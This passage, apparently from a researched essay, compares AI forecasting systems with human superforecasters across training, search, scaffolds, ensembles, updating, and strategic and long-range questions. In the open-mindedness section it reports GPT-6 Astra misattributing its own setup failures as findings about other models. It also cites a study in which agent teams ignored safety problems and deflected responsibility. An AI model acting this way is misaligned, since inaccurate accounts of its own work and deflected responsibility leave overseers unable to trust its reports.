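Parity also does not show how AI would compare with people at their best. FutureEval's professionals can talk to each other, which addresses part of Good Judgment's objection to ForecastBench, but they do not revise their forecasts over months as the elite teams did in IARPA's tournament. Political questions that matter to decision-makers are a small part of both contests. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) reports forecasts on such questions by Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those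 of experts. Even after all of these questions have resolved, the comparison will need care, because the systems answered on different dates between mid-June and late July and the later ones could use more news.

An AI system that only matches human forecasters in accuracy can still be much faster and cheaper. FutureSearch's system read 212 sources and answered one of Alexander's questions in five minutes for $8. He estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. An organisation with such a system could afford forecasts on thousands of questions that it would never have put to a human team.

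## What makes one AI forecaster better than another

Researchers can run experiments on AI forecasters that they cannot run on people. They can change the language model inside a system and keep everything else the same, or train one copy of a model and compare it with an untrained copy. In an ablation, they remove one component, such as the search tool, and measure how much accuracy the system loses. These tests show which of the factors that matter for human forecasters also matter for AI systems.

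### General capability

More capable models make better forecasts, at least over the long run. Metaculus runs many language models on the same questions with the same simple prompt and gives each one a peer score. A score of 10 means the model gave the actual outcome about 10% more probability than its competitors typically did. In a summary of its own research, Metaculus (2026) estimates that the best available models have improved by about 0.9 points a month. GPT-5.1 scores roughly 16 points higher than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a year and a half earlier.

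Differences within a generation are much less clear. In spring 2026, Metaculus ranked 65 of these bots on 327 questions. GPT-5.1 came first with 11.3 points, but its margin of error (7.2 to 15.5) includes the scores of the next four bots. The newer GPT-5.2 came third with 8.6, and o3, a model from early 2025, was just behind it with 8.5.

Some models entered more than once, with different amounts of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.9 with a large reasoning budget and 6.2 without one, and GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 and 6.5. Both versions of a model learned from the same data, so comparing them nearly separates the effect of reasoning from that of knowledge. Extra reasoning seems to have raised the probability the models assigned to the actual outcome by 2% or 3%, although the margins of error overlap.

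In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), researchers had models predict how much money new ventures would raise, then compared the models' accuracy with their scores on three benchmarks: MMLU-Pro for broad knowledge, Humanity's Last Exam for expert-level reasoning and LiveCodeBench for programming. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam correlated most strongly with accuracy. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. The three abilities are hard to separate because developers tend to improve them all at once, and the leading models score so highly on MMLU-Pro that their scores barely differ.

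Ratings of models' written reasoning support the same conclusion. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), GPT-5 scored 4.14 out of 5 for combining its evidence into an argument, while Llama 4 Scout, the lowest-rated model, scored 2.29. Their scores for use of sources were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.97.

These results aren't directly comparable to the correlation of 0.2 between intelligence and accuracy in people, because AI models differ in several ways at once. The Good Judgment volunteers lived through the same events and could read the same news, whereas a newer model usually has better training data and a later knowledge cutoff (the date when that data ends) than an older one, and may also be larger. The cutoff alone can matter a lot. Metaculus cites a benchmark on which performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as the models' training data aged.

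The size of the correlation also depends on which models are compared. In Metaculus's first four contests, the choice of model affected a bot's score more than anything else. By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 developers who answered a survey were using frontier models, the most capable available. In Metaculus's spring 2026 survey, using a recent flagship model for the final forecast had a correlation of only 0.20 with the score. The match with the human figure is a coincidence, but range restriction probably lowers both.

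### Training on resolved questions

The closest AI equivalent of Good Judgment's 45-minute lesson is reinforcement learning on questions that have already resolved. The model forecasts an event that happened after its knowledge cutoff, a program scores the forecast, and training makes high-scoring forecasts more likely. Developers repeat this over thousands of questions.

In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model trained this way beat both its untrained version and larger models, on 500 generated questions and 293 from Metaculus. Asking the untrained model several times and taking the median helped only modestly. Metaculus gives Brier scores of 0.179 for a trained model with 32 billion parameters and 0.211 for an untrained one with 235 billion. (Both are on the 0–1 scale.)

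Mantic had a similar result with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Training raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8 on a logarithmic scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. This is equivalent to raising the probability it typically gave to the actual outcome from 65% to 69%. The trained model was level with Gemini 3 Pro, then one of the best general-purpose models.

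Part of what models learn from training may simply be to give low probabilities more often. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested three older models without search on 568 Metaculus questions and found that they overestimated the chance of "yes" by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained model did, and all the trained models had better Brier scores and calibration on 965 new questions.

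A formula can do some of this with less computing power. Metaculus found that adjusting bots' finished forecasts based on their past errors improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) therefore calls for comparisons between training and recalibration that use the same data and computing power. But this recalibration doesn't change how a model ranks events by likelihood. The model trained on Brier scores was also the best at ranking events, so training probably did more than make its probabilities more cautious.

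The training reward matters too. Developers usually train models to reason by rewarding correct answers, for example in mathematics. Such a model gains nothing by admitting doubt, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) warns that its calibration can get worse even as its accuracy improves. Greater problem-solving ability therefore does not guarantee better probabilities. One remedy is to reward both correct answers and a good Brier score. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model this way on about 50,000 questions, and it worked better than rewarding the Brier score alone, which gave the model little incentive to find the right answer to a hard question when its confidence was low.

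These experiments are cleaner than the human ones in one respect, because the trained and untrained models start identical. The main doubt is whether the gains carry over to live forecasting, since most of the tests use events that had already happened. Metaculus notes that the trained open models have at best caught up with frontier models. Outside developers generally cannot train frontier models this way.

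### Knowledge and search

Political knowledge predicted human accuracy only weakly, perhaps because volunteers could look up whatever they didn't know. A language model without search can't do that, so it may know a lot but still lack the past several months of news. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025), on a system from the hedge fund Bridgewater, measures how much accuracy is lost without search on ForecastBench questions. The table gives Brier scores.

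| | Without the market price | With the market price |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| With search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

Search lowered the score by 27% whether or not the system had the market price. The price alone gave 42% of the benefit of search, presumably because it reflects what other people have already learned.

Because the questions in this test had already resolved, it could overstate the value of search if some results revealed the outcome, or understate it if the model remembered the outcome from training. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the memory problem, according to a study that Metaculus cites. Live forecasts avoid both problems. In one live test of the Bridgewater system, removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times as high.

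*WorldReasoner* (2026) compares search with more elaborate reasoning. Models answered 58.7% of questions correctly without help and 68.8% with search. When they simulated causes and effects without search, they scored 56.6%, no better than when they answered directly. Adding a map of causes and effects to search lowered accuracy to 64.4%. At least in this test, current information helped more than elaborate reasoning.

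Search quality matters as much as having search at all. In the Bridgewater test, the weakest search method was about as good as no search, and the best let the model choose new searches based on what it had already found. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, recorded every two days what four commercial search services returned for 150 questions, then gave these saved results to different models. The results were recorded before the outcomes were known, so they couldn't contain the answers. Changing the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models.

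That 0.043 is the largest difference they found, but it may not be a lasting advantage for one service. Metaculus found that no search provider consistently did better than the others over three seasons.

More information can also make a forecast worse. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that news articles improved accuracy in some subject areas and reduced it in others. Models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events, or stopped following the question's definitions. In Satopää and colleagues' model of human forecasting, these mistakes would count mostly as noise.

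### Scaffolds

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the scaffold behind Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and filters the results for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding improves a bot's forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In autumn 2025, the five best bots with scaffolds beat simple bots built on the same models by 5 to 11 peer points per question. Model progress adds 0.9 points a month, so this lead is equivalent to 6 to 12 months of progress, and nine is the middle of that range.

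This estimate is rough. Metaculus chose the five bots because they had done well, so luck probably inflates their lead. But the simple bots also had access to current news, so the estimate leaves out much of the value of search. A scaffold also cannot make up for a weak model. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) reports that better prompts did not bring older models up to the level of frontier models.

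Scaffolds have become more important as the contests have become more competitive. Metaculus's own simple bots placed 4th, 6th, 1st and 2nd in its first four contests and 10th in autumn 2025. In spring 2026, none reached the top ten. After the autumn 2025 contest, Metaculus concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses frontier models.

It is harder to say which parts of a scaffold help. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that models the question to work out what evidence is needed, then searches for that evidence and combines it using odds. If an event starts with a probability of 85% and two independent pieces of evidence each double the odds, the probability rises to 96%. Adding ten percentage points for each piece would give an impossible 105%. Every tested change to this design made the forecasts worse. Searching before modelling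 the question, for example, raised the Brier score from 0.080 to 0.088.

But the test covered only 37 events. If one version gave an event a 90% chance, another gave it 70%, and it did not happen, that event alone would put their average scores 0.0086 apart, which is more than the effect of searching first.

Metaculus's surveys of bot makers cover more systems but cannot show cause and effect. The table gives correlations between a bot's features and its score in two consecutive contests.

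| Feature | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Limits on extreme probabilities | 0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Explicit calculation of base rates | 0.38 (prize winners only) | 0.02 |
| Hours spent on development | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Most of these correlations changed a lot in a few months, so they are a poor guide to building a bot. In spring, Metaculus tested 33 features and found none significant after correcting for the number of tests. Four had *p*-values below 0.05, while chance alone would produce one or two. The surveys are also too small to rule out useful effects. With about 42 bots, a measured correlation of 0.20 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5.

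Looking up similar questions was associated with better results in both the autumn and spring surveys. In autumn, 34% of prize winners did it and none of the other respondents did. In spring, it correlated with the score at 0.34. This could be the same skill as finding a comparison class, the most useful part of the human training. However, the spring survey also counted checking prediction markets as looking up similar questions, so some bots may have copied the crowd's forecast, as Good Judgment suspects ForecastBench entries of doing.

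### Teams of AI forecasters

As *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) explains, averaging helps AI systems for the same reason that it helps people, which is that partly independent errors cancel out. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an exact formula for the gain:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average forecast.

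Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 60% and 80%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while the average of their forecasts, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09. The gain of 0.01 comes entirely from their disagreement, so averaging two copies of a model that both answer 70% gains nothing.

Different companies' models often make the same mistakes. In Spiro's study, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro correlated at 0.77 on average. If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors that correlate at *ρ*, and none is consistently too high or too low, averaging them leaves a fraction

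*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *n*

of the original squared error. With a correlation of 0.77, combining three models removes about 15% of the error, and no number of similar models could remove more than 23%.

Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people and concludes that the models work almost like a single oracle. The contrast is probably misleading, because Spiro defines an error as the probability minus the outcome, which includes irreducible uncertainty. If ten people correctly give each flip of a coin a 50% chance of heads, they all have the same "error" on every flip and their errors are perfectly correlated, although none of them has made a mistake. Good human forecasters would also have highly correlated errors by this measure.

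Multiple-choice tests give better evidence of shared mistakes because their answers don't depend on luck. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were substantially correlated on these tests too, and more so for more accurate models. Combining models may therefore improve accuracy less as the models get better.

Aitchison and colleagues at Mantic tested all 101 ways to combine five forecasts from five models, with at most three from any one model, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used two forecasts from Mantic's trained version of gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok was only third in accuracy on its own, but replacing it lowered the combination's score by 1.7 points because its forecasts were less like the others'. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points.

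The best team was picked on the same questions used to score it, so its advantage is probably exaggerated, and no margins of error are given. The contests offer little support for combining models. In the spring survey, bots that combined several models scored no better than other bots (a correlation of −0.10).

Larger teams of bots aren't always better. Among the spring bots, teams of two to ten did about equally well against the professionals, and larger teams did worse. Wilson found that teams of 30 or more also did worse in the summer, with scores falling to −12.08 for all 274 bots, compared with −0.26 for the ten best. A simple median gives weak bots the same weight as strong ones, and the weak bots' errors do not cancel out if they tend to be in the same direction.

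There is less evidence for having AI agents discuss a question than for averaging their forecasts. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six multi-agent designs with a single agent on tests of reasoning, coding and tool use. At most one design did better, and the others scored 2.6 to 11.3 points lower and cost more to run. The study used GPT-4.1, an older model, and did not test forecasting. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied software projects run by newer models and found that agents in teams were less likely than single agents to check for safety failures in the whole system, and more likely to ignore problems or deflect responsibility for them. Human teams in the Good Judgment Project gained from sharing news and criticising each other's reasoning, but it is unclear whether discussion gives AI teams much benefit beyond averaging.

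### Updating and consistency

Frequent updating was one of the best predictors of human accuracy, mainly because it kept forecasts current. If its owner is willing to pay, an AI system can make a new forecast every hour without needing the enthusiasm that kept the best volunteers coming back, but it still has to change its forecast by the right amount.

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) gave models evidence from after their knowledge cutoff and compared their revisions with those of human forecasters. The models often revised their forecasts in the right direction, but by much too little.

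More capable models may be better at revising their probabilities. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models' revisions with those required by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Larger models agreed with the theorem much more closely, with a correlation of 0.906 between agreement and the logarithm of model size. However, all the models revised too little. Agreement was measured as the correlation between a model's revisions and the correct ones, so a model that always revised half as much as it should could still get a perfect score.

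The length of the interaction also matters. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, revised its beliefs by about the right amount early in a repeated game but by too little later.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found the opposite problem in models planning laboratory experiments, which overreacted to new results. No single adjustment would therefore correct every system. The paper's test, like the one Atanasov and colleagues used on human forecasters, rests on the principle that rational beliefs should not move more than the evidence justifies. The opposite results could come from differences in the models or in the tasks, since a news article is harder to interpret than a laboratory measurement.

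Inconsistency across related questions is a separate weakness. Most systems answer each question separately, so their forecasts can contradict each other. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes this as typical. If a system gives one candidate in a two-way election a 40% chance of winning and the other 50%, at least one number must be wrong. Adding five points to each would make the forecasts consistent, but it could also make the more accurate one worse. The paper proposes going back to the evidence and reasoning behind both. The Good Judgment Project's scenario training taught people to look for the same kind of contradiction.

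### Open-mindedness

An AI system's behavior at work is better evidence of its open-mindedness than a questionnaire would be, because a model can easily give the answers that sound best. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

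*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment, from an earlier version of the test, in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models instead of suspecting its own set-up. A forecaster who similarly failed to suspect their own method would keep defending a bad estimate.

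These tasks were not forecasting questions, so they don't show how much the habit reduces forecasting accuracy. A scaffold can partly compensate by running several independent attempts, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. Asking a model to criticise its own forecast is less promising. In the spring survey, bots that did this scored about the same as those that did not (correlation −0.07).

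### Human and AI evidence compared

In the table below, "strong" means experiments or several independent data sets support the effect. "Moderate" means the evidence is consistent but leaves the cause or size of the effect unclear, and "weak" means the evidence is indirect, contradictory or based on very few cases.

| Factor | Human evidence | Strength | AI evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
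| General capability | Intelligence correlates with accuracy at 0.2 to 0.3 | Strong for a link, moderate for a cause | Newer, more capable models forecast better with the same prompt | Strong for the trend, weak for which ability matters |
| Training | A lesson of under an hour improves accuracy by about 0.3 standard deviations | Strong | Training on resolved questions improves accuracy and calibration | Strong on past events, moderate for live forecasting |
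| Knowledge | Political knowledge correlates with accuracy at 0.1 to 0.2 | Moderate | Search lowers the Brier score by about a quarter, but poor search adds little | Strong |
| Method | Forecasts based on comparison classes were the most accurate | Moderate | Good scaffolds are worth roughly 6 to 12 months of model progress | Moderate overall, weak for single components |
| Teamwork | Teams improve accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations | Strong | Averaging a few good forecasts helps, but shared errors limit the gain | Moderate for averaging, weak for discussion |
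| Updating | Frequent updating correlates with accuracy at 0.3 to 0.5 | Strong for a link, weak for a cause | Systems can update at any time, but some revise too little and others too much | Weak |
| Open-mindedness | Questionnaires correlate with accuracy at 0 to 0.2 | Weak | Models rely on first attempts and prefer their own work, but the effect on forecasts is unknown | Weak |

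## Whether tournament accuracy carries over to strategic questions

The best AI systems are about level with top human forecasters on standard contest questions. Those questions have clear definitions, most resolve within months, and the forecasters have almost no influence on the answers. Anyone choosing a strategy also needs answers to other kinds of question:

| Kind of question | What it asks | Example |
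|---|---|---|
| Conditional | How likely is Y if X happens? | If the Democrats win the next election, how likely is a stock market crash? |
| Causal | Would X bring about Y? | Would a Democratic victory make a crash more likely? |
| Long-range | What will happen over a decade or more? | Will Saudi Arabia declare itself a nuclear power within 25 years? |
| Unprecedented | How likely is an event with no close precedent? | Will the US and China sign a treaty to slow down AI? |
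| About opponents who react | What will happen if others respond to the forecast or the plan? | Will the enemy attack the pass we have just reinforced? |

Forecasting contests provide little evidence about accuracy on most strategic questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the questions that had resolved by early 2026 were mostly short-range and rich in data, while longer-range questions that need more judgement were still open.

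### Conditional and causal questions

Preseen, Mantic and FutureSearch already offer conditional forecasts, but there is little evidence of how accurate they are. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around November 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems did not seem to fully understand the conditional questions. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. They would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. Alexander's account is second-hand and gives no figures, and the test used older models. The institute is working on a better test.

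Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can mislead about cause. In Alexander's example, voters may elect the Democrats because the economy is already in trouble, and the trouble may then continue. A bad economy would be more likely after a Democratic victory even if the victory did no harm.

Suppose the economy has an even chance of being weak before an election. If it is weak, the opposition has a 75% chance of winning and the chance of a recession is 70%. If it is healthy, these figures are 25% and 30%. The winner has no effect on the economy. The chance of a recession after an opposition victory is then 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%, while after a government victory it is 40%. Both forecasts are correct, but a donor could not make a recession less likely by helping the government win.

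The usual remedy is to make separate forecasts for each state of the economy. In this example, the chance of a recession is 70% in a weak economy whoever wins, and 30% in a healthy one, so the apparent effect disappears. Real cases have more than one such factor, and ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI system. The method still fails if the forecaster leaves out an important factor, and Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

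Astral Codex Ten suggests instead asking an AI system the causal question directly. Prediction markets cannot answer it, because they need an observable event to settle the bets. But nobody could grade the system's answer either, since only one party wins the election and we never see what would have happened if the other had won.

### Experiments in Freeciv

Researchers can see both outcomes in a computer game such as Freeciv, an open-source strategy game modelled on the *Civilization* series, in which players build rival empires. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on, as many times as they like.

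*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) turns a computer game into a forecasting test. The forecaster reads a report on the state of the game and answers questions about its future. The program then continues the game and scores the answers immediately. It can create pairs of worlds that differ by a single intervention, so causal forecasts can be scored. It can also generate many examples of events that are rare in real life.

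*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) used the same benchmark to study sudden changes such as wars, conquests and changes of regime. AI players competed against each other, and language models had to predict, for example, whether the Romans would have more money on turn 180 than on turn 60. The paper concludes that more capable models make worse forecasts "when it matters most". Models can extrapolate real trends in the games, but a model that is too confident in those trends does badly when a war breaks them.

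This is worrying for strategy, which often depends on breaks in a trend. But a forecaster's record on shocks alone can be misleading. Suppose one forecaster always gives a trend a 95% chance of continuing and another always gives it 70%. When the trend breaks, their Brier scores are 0.90 and 0.49 on the 0–1 scale, where lower is better. But the first forecaster has the better average score if trends break less than 17.5% of the time. Greater confidence is a fault only if shocks are too frequent to justify it, or if the forecaster missed signs that one was coming.

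It is also unclear how far results from Freeciv apply elsewhere. Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to forecast, but sees no obvious reason why the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal accuracy should differ from those in the game. They might differ because a game has fixed rules. A model given the rules can predict what an intervention would do, whereas people disagree about what causes recessions or wars.

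### Opponents who react

Some forecasts change the outcome. Suppose a general announces where the enemy will attack, and the enemy reads the announcement and attacks somewhere else. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) includes an extreme case in which the outcome follows the distribution *P*₀ if the forecast is *P*₁, and follows *P*₁ if the forecast is anything else. Every forecast is then wrong, so more intelligence would not help.

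An accurate forecast is impossible only if the enemy switches abruptly. If the enemy's chance of attacking in the north falls steadily from 80% to 20% as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, a forecast of 50% is exactly right, but it doesn't help the general decide where to put the troops.

Conditional forecasts partly avoid this problem. The general can instead forecast whether the northern defences would hold *if* the enemy attacked there. The correct answer does not depend on what the general says, as long as the forecast affects the battle only by influencing where the enemy attacks.

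But such forecasts are hard to check. If a confident forecast about the north leads the enemy to go south instead, nobody learns whether it was right. The paper therefore distinguishes forecasts that are correct for the conditions that can occur once the forecast is known from forecasts that are also correct for the conditions that can't. A forecaster could always be right about the conditions that can occur and still be wrong about the alternatives, which a strategist needs to compare before choosing a plan.

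Outcomes can also depend on the strategist's own performance. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* tested predictions of how much money other people's ventures would raise. It notes that acquisitions differ because their success partly depends on whether the buyer can merge the two organisations. The models also worked from standardised summaries, which are much tidier than the information that managers get.

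### Forecasts over decades

Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, mostly covers forecasts of one to five years. Accuracy fell as events became more distant, and specialists did little better in their own fields than people from other fields did. The book is often cited as proof that long-range political forecasting is hopeless, but it contains no results for periods longer than five years.

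*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) fills some of this gap with forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Participants estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives forecasters a reasonable chance of being accurate. The table shows average Brier scores over all three periods, on the 0–1 scale.

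| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where a change occurred within 25 years | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
| Specialists' score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Score for always giving the true average frequency | about 0.08 | about 0.13 |
| Increase in error per year of distance | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Both groups beat a rule based on the true average frequency, which nobody could have known in advance, so some foresight over 25 years is possible. Specialists had a clear advantage on nuclear weapons but none on borders. Poast (2023) suggests in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* that nuclear proliferation is so technical that even a well-informed amateur will miss important points.

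The evidence is thin, though. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and 15 of these 47 counted as nuclear specialists. The five nuclear "changes" involve only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea each appear in both years' questions and India appears in one. The main significance test treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate results, which overstates the amount of independent evidence. Participants worked quickly, and their scale had no option between 0% and 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero.

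Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons by 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

Long-range forecasters must also combine yearly risks correctly. If an event has a constant and independent chance *f* of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A risk of 1% a year becomes 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century. Adding the yearly risks would give 100% for the century, and averaging them would give 1%.

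Even superforecasters make mistakes of this kind. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a survey in which superforecasters' median probability of the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. The probability by 2100 cannot be lower, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

Old forecasts could provide more data, but many are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow by 55%, to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast gave no margin of error, so it is unclear whether it should count as a success.

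### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters' best tool is the comparison class, and unprecedented events don't have one. When Alexander asked about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. He did not accept these numbers, because he doubted that the systems' record on ordinary questions applied to this one. The agreement between the two systems is weak support for their forecasts, since AI systems tend to make the same mistakes.

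The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest attempt to apply tournament methods to strategic questions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams and tried to persuade each other. Most of the questions concern the distant future, but 38 of the 172 have now resolved.

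The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to what actually happened in AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
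| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. In climate technology, both groups were too optimistic. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Their better results on AI may therefore owe as much to optimism as to insight.

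Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or trends that continued, which favors such rules.

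Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed strongly about the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts. People's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so their records so far do not show which group to believe.

The organisers could not wait for results on questions about the years after 2030, so they rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. People who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and many of them knew each other. The method may therefore reward knowing a group's opinions as well as good judgement about the future.

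### Forecasts of AI progress

A government or company trying to win a race in AI has to predict how fast its own systems and its rivals' will improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of such predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI researchers underestimated it by less, and leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

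The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Each of the seven Millennium Prize problems carries a $1 million prize, and six were still open. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one of them by December 2027. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave it a 5% chance of doing so that year.

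On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November.

The exact wording of a question can hide how wrong a forecast was about the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a similar question that requires official recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication. The superforecaster Dan Mayland noticed this rule and gave only a 2% chance for 2027. His forecast will almost certainly earn an excellent Brier score. But AI solved a problem in 2026,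 so anyone who read the forecast as a prediction of what AI could do would have been badly misled. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the median of about 20% among both superforecasters and experts, and these forecasts may prove too low.

Some predictions of AI progress have held up much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey that asked people to predict benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but fairly close on the other benchmarks. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

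Forecasters can also overestimate how fast AI will advance. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very fast progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The scenario was still among the more accurate predictions.

Todd blames his errors partly on a change of trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is sensible under uncertainty, but it will produce repeated underestimates if the faster trend continues.

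### Whether the misses discredit good forecasters

According to Alexander, some experts see no problem to explain. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and surprises about AI tend to come together because they share a cause. If language models improve faster than expected, forecasts about MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad will all be wrong at once.

The tournament's four AI outcomes count much more heavily against superforecasters if they were independent. In that case, superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, which would badly damage their reputation. If a single hidden factor decided all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities, and the superforecasters would have made one unlucky judgement about the pace of AI.

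*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives a simple model of the problem. Someone secretly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, each toss in a later series has a two-thirds chance of heads; if it lands tails, each has a one-third chance. A forecaster who knows only these rules should say 50% before the series begins. Another forecaster bets that the secret coin landed heads and always says 67%. On the 0–1 scale, the first can expect a Brier score of 0.25 either way. The second can expect 0.22 if the bet is right and 0.33 if it is wrong, which is worse on average. But the bet is right half the time, and the reckless forecaster will then probably win a long contest and may be credited with insight rather than luck.

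This is a good defence of forecasters who had to answer all their questions in 2022, but a weaker one for people who could watch the results come in. In the coin model, each head doubles the odds that the secret coin landed heads. After four heads, those odds are 16 to 1, and a good forecaster should give the next toss about a 65% chance of heads. Someone who still says 50% is ignoring evidence rather than being cautious.

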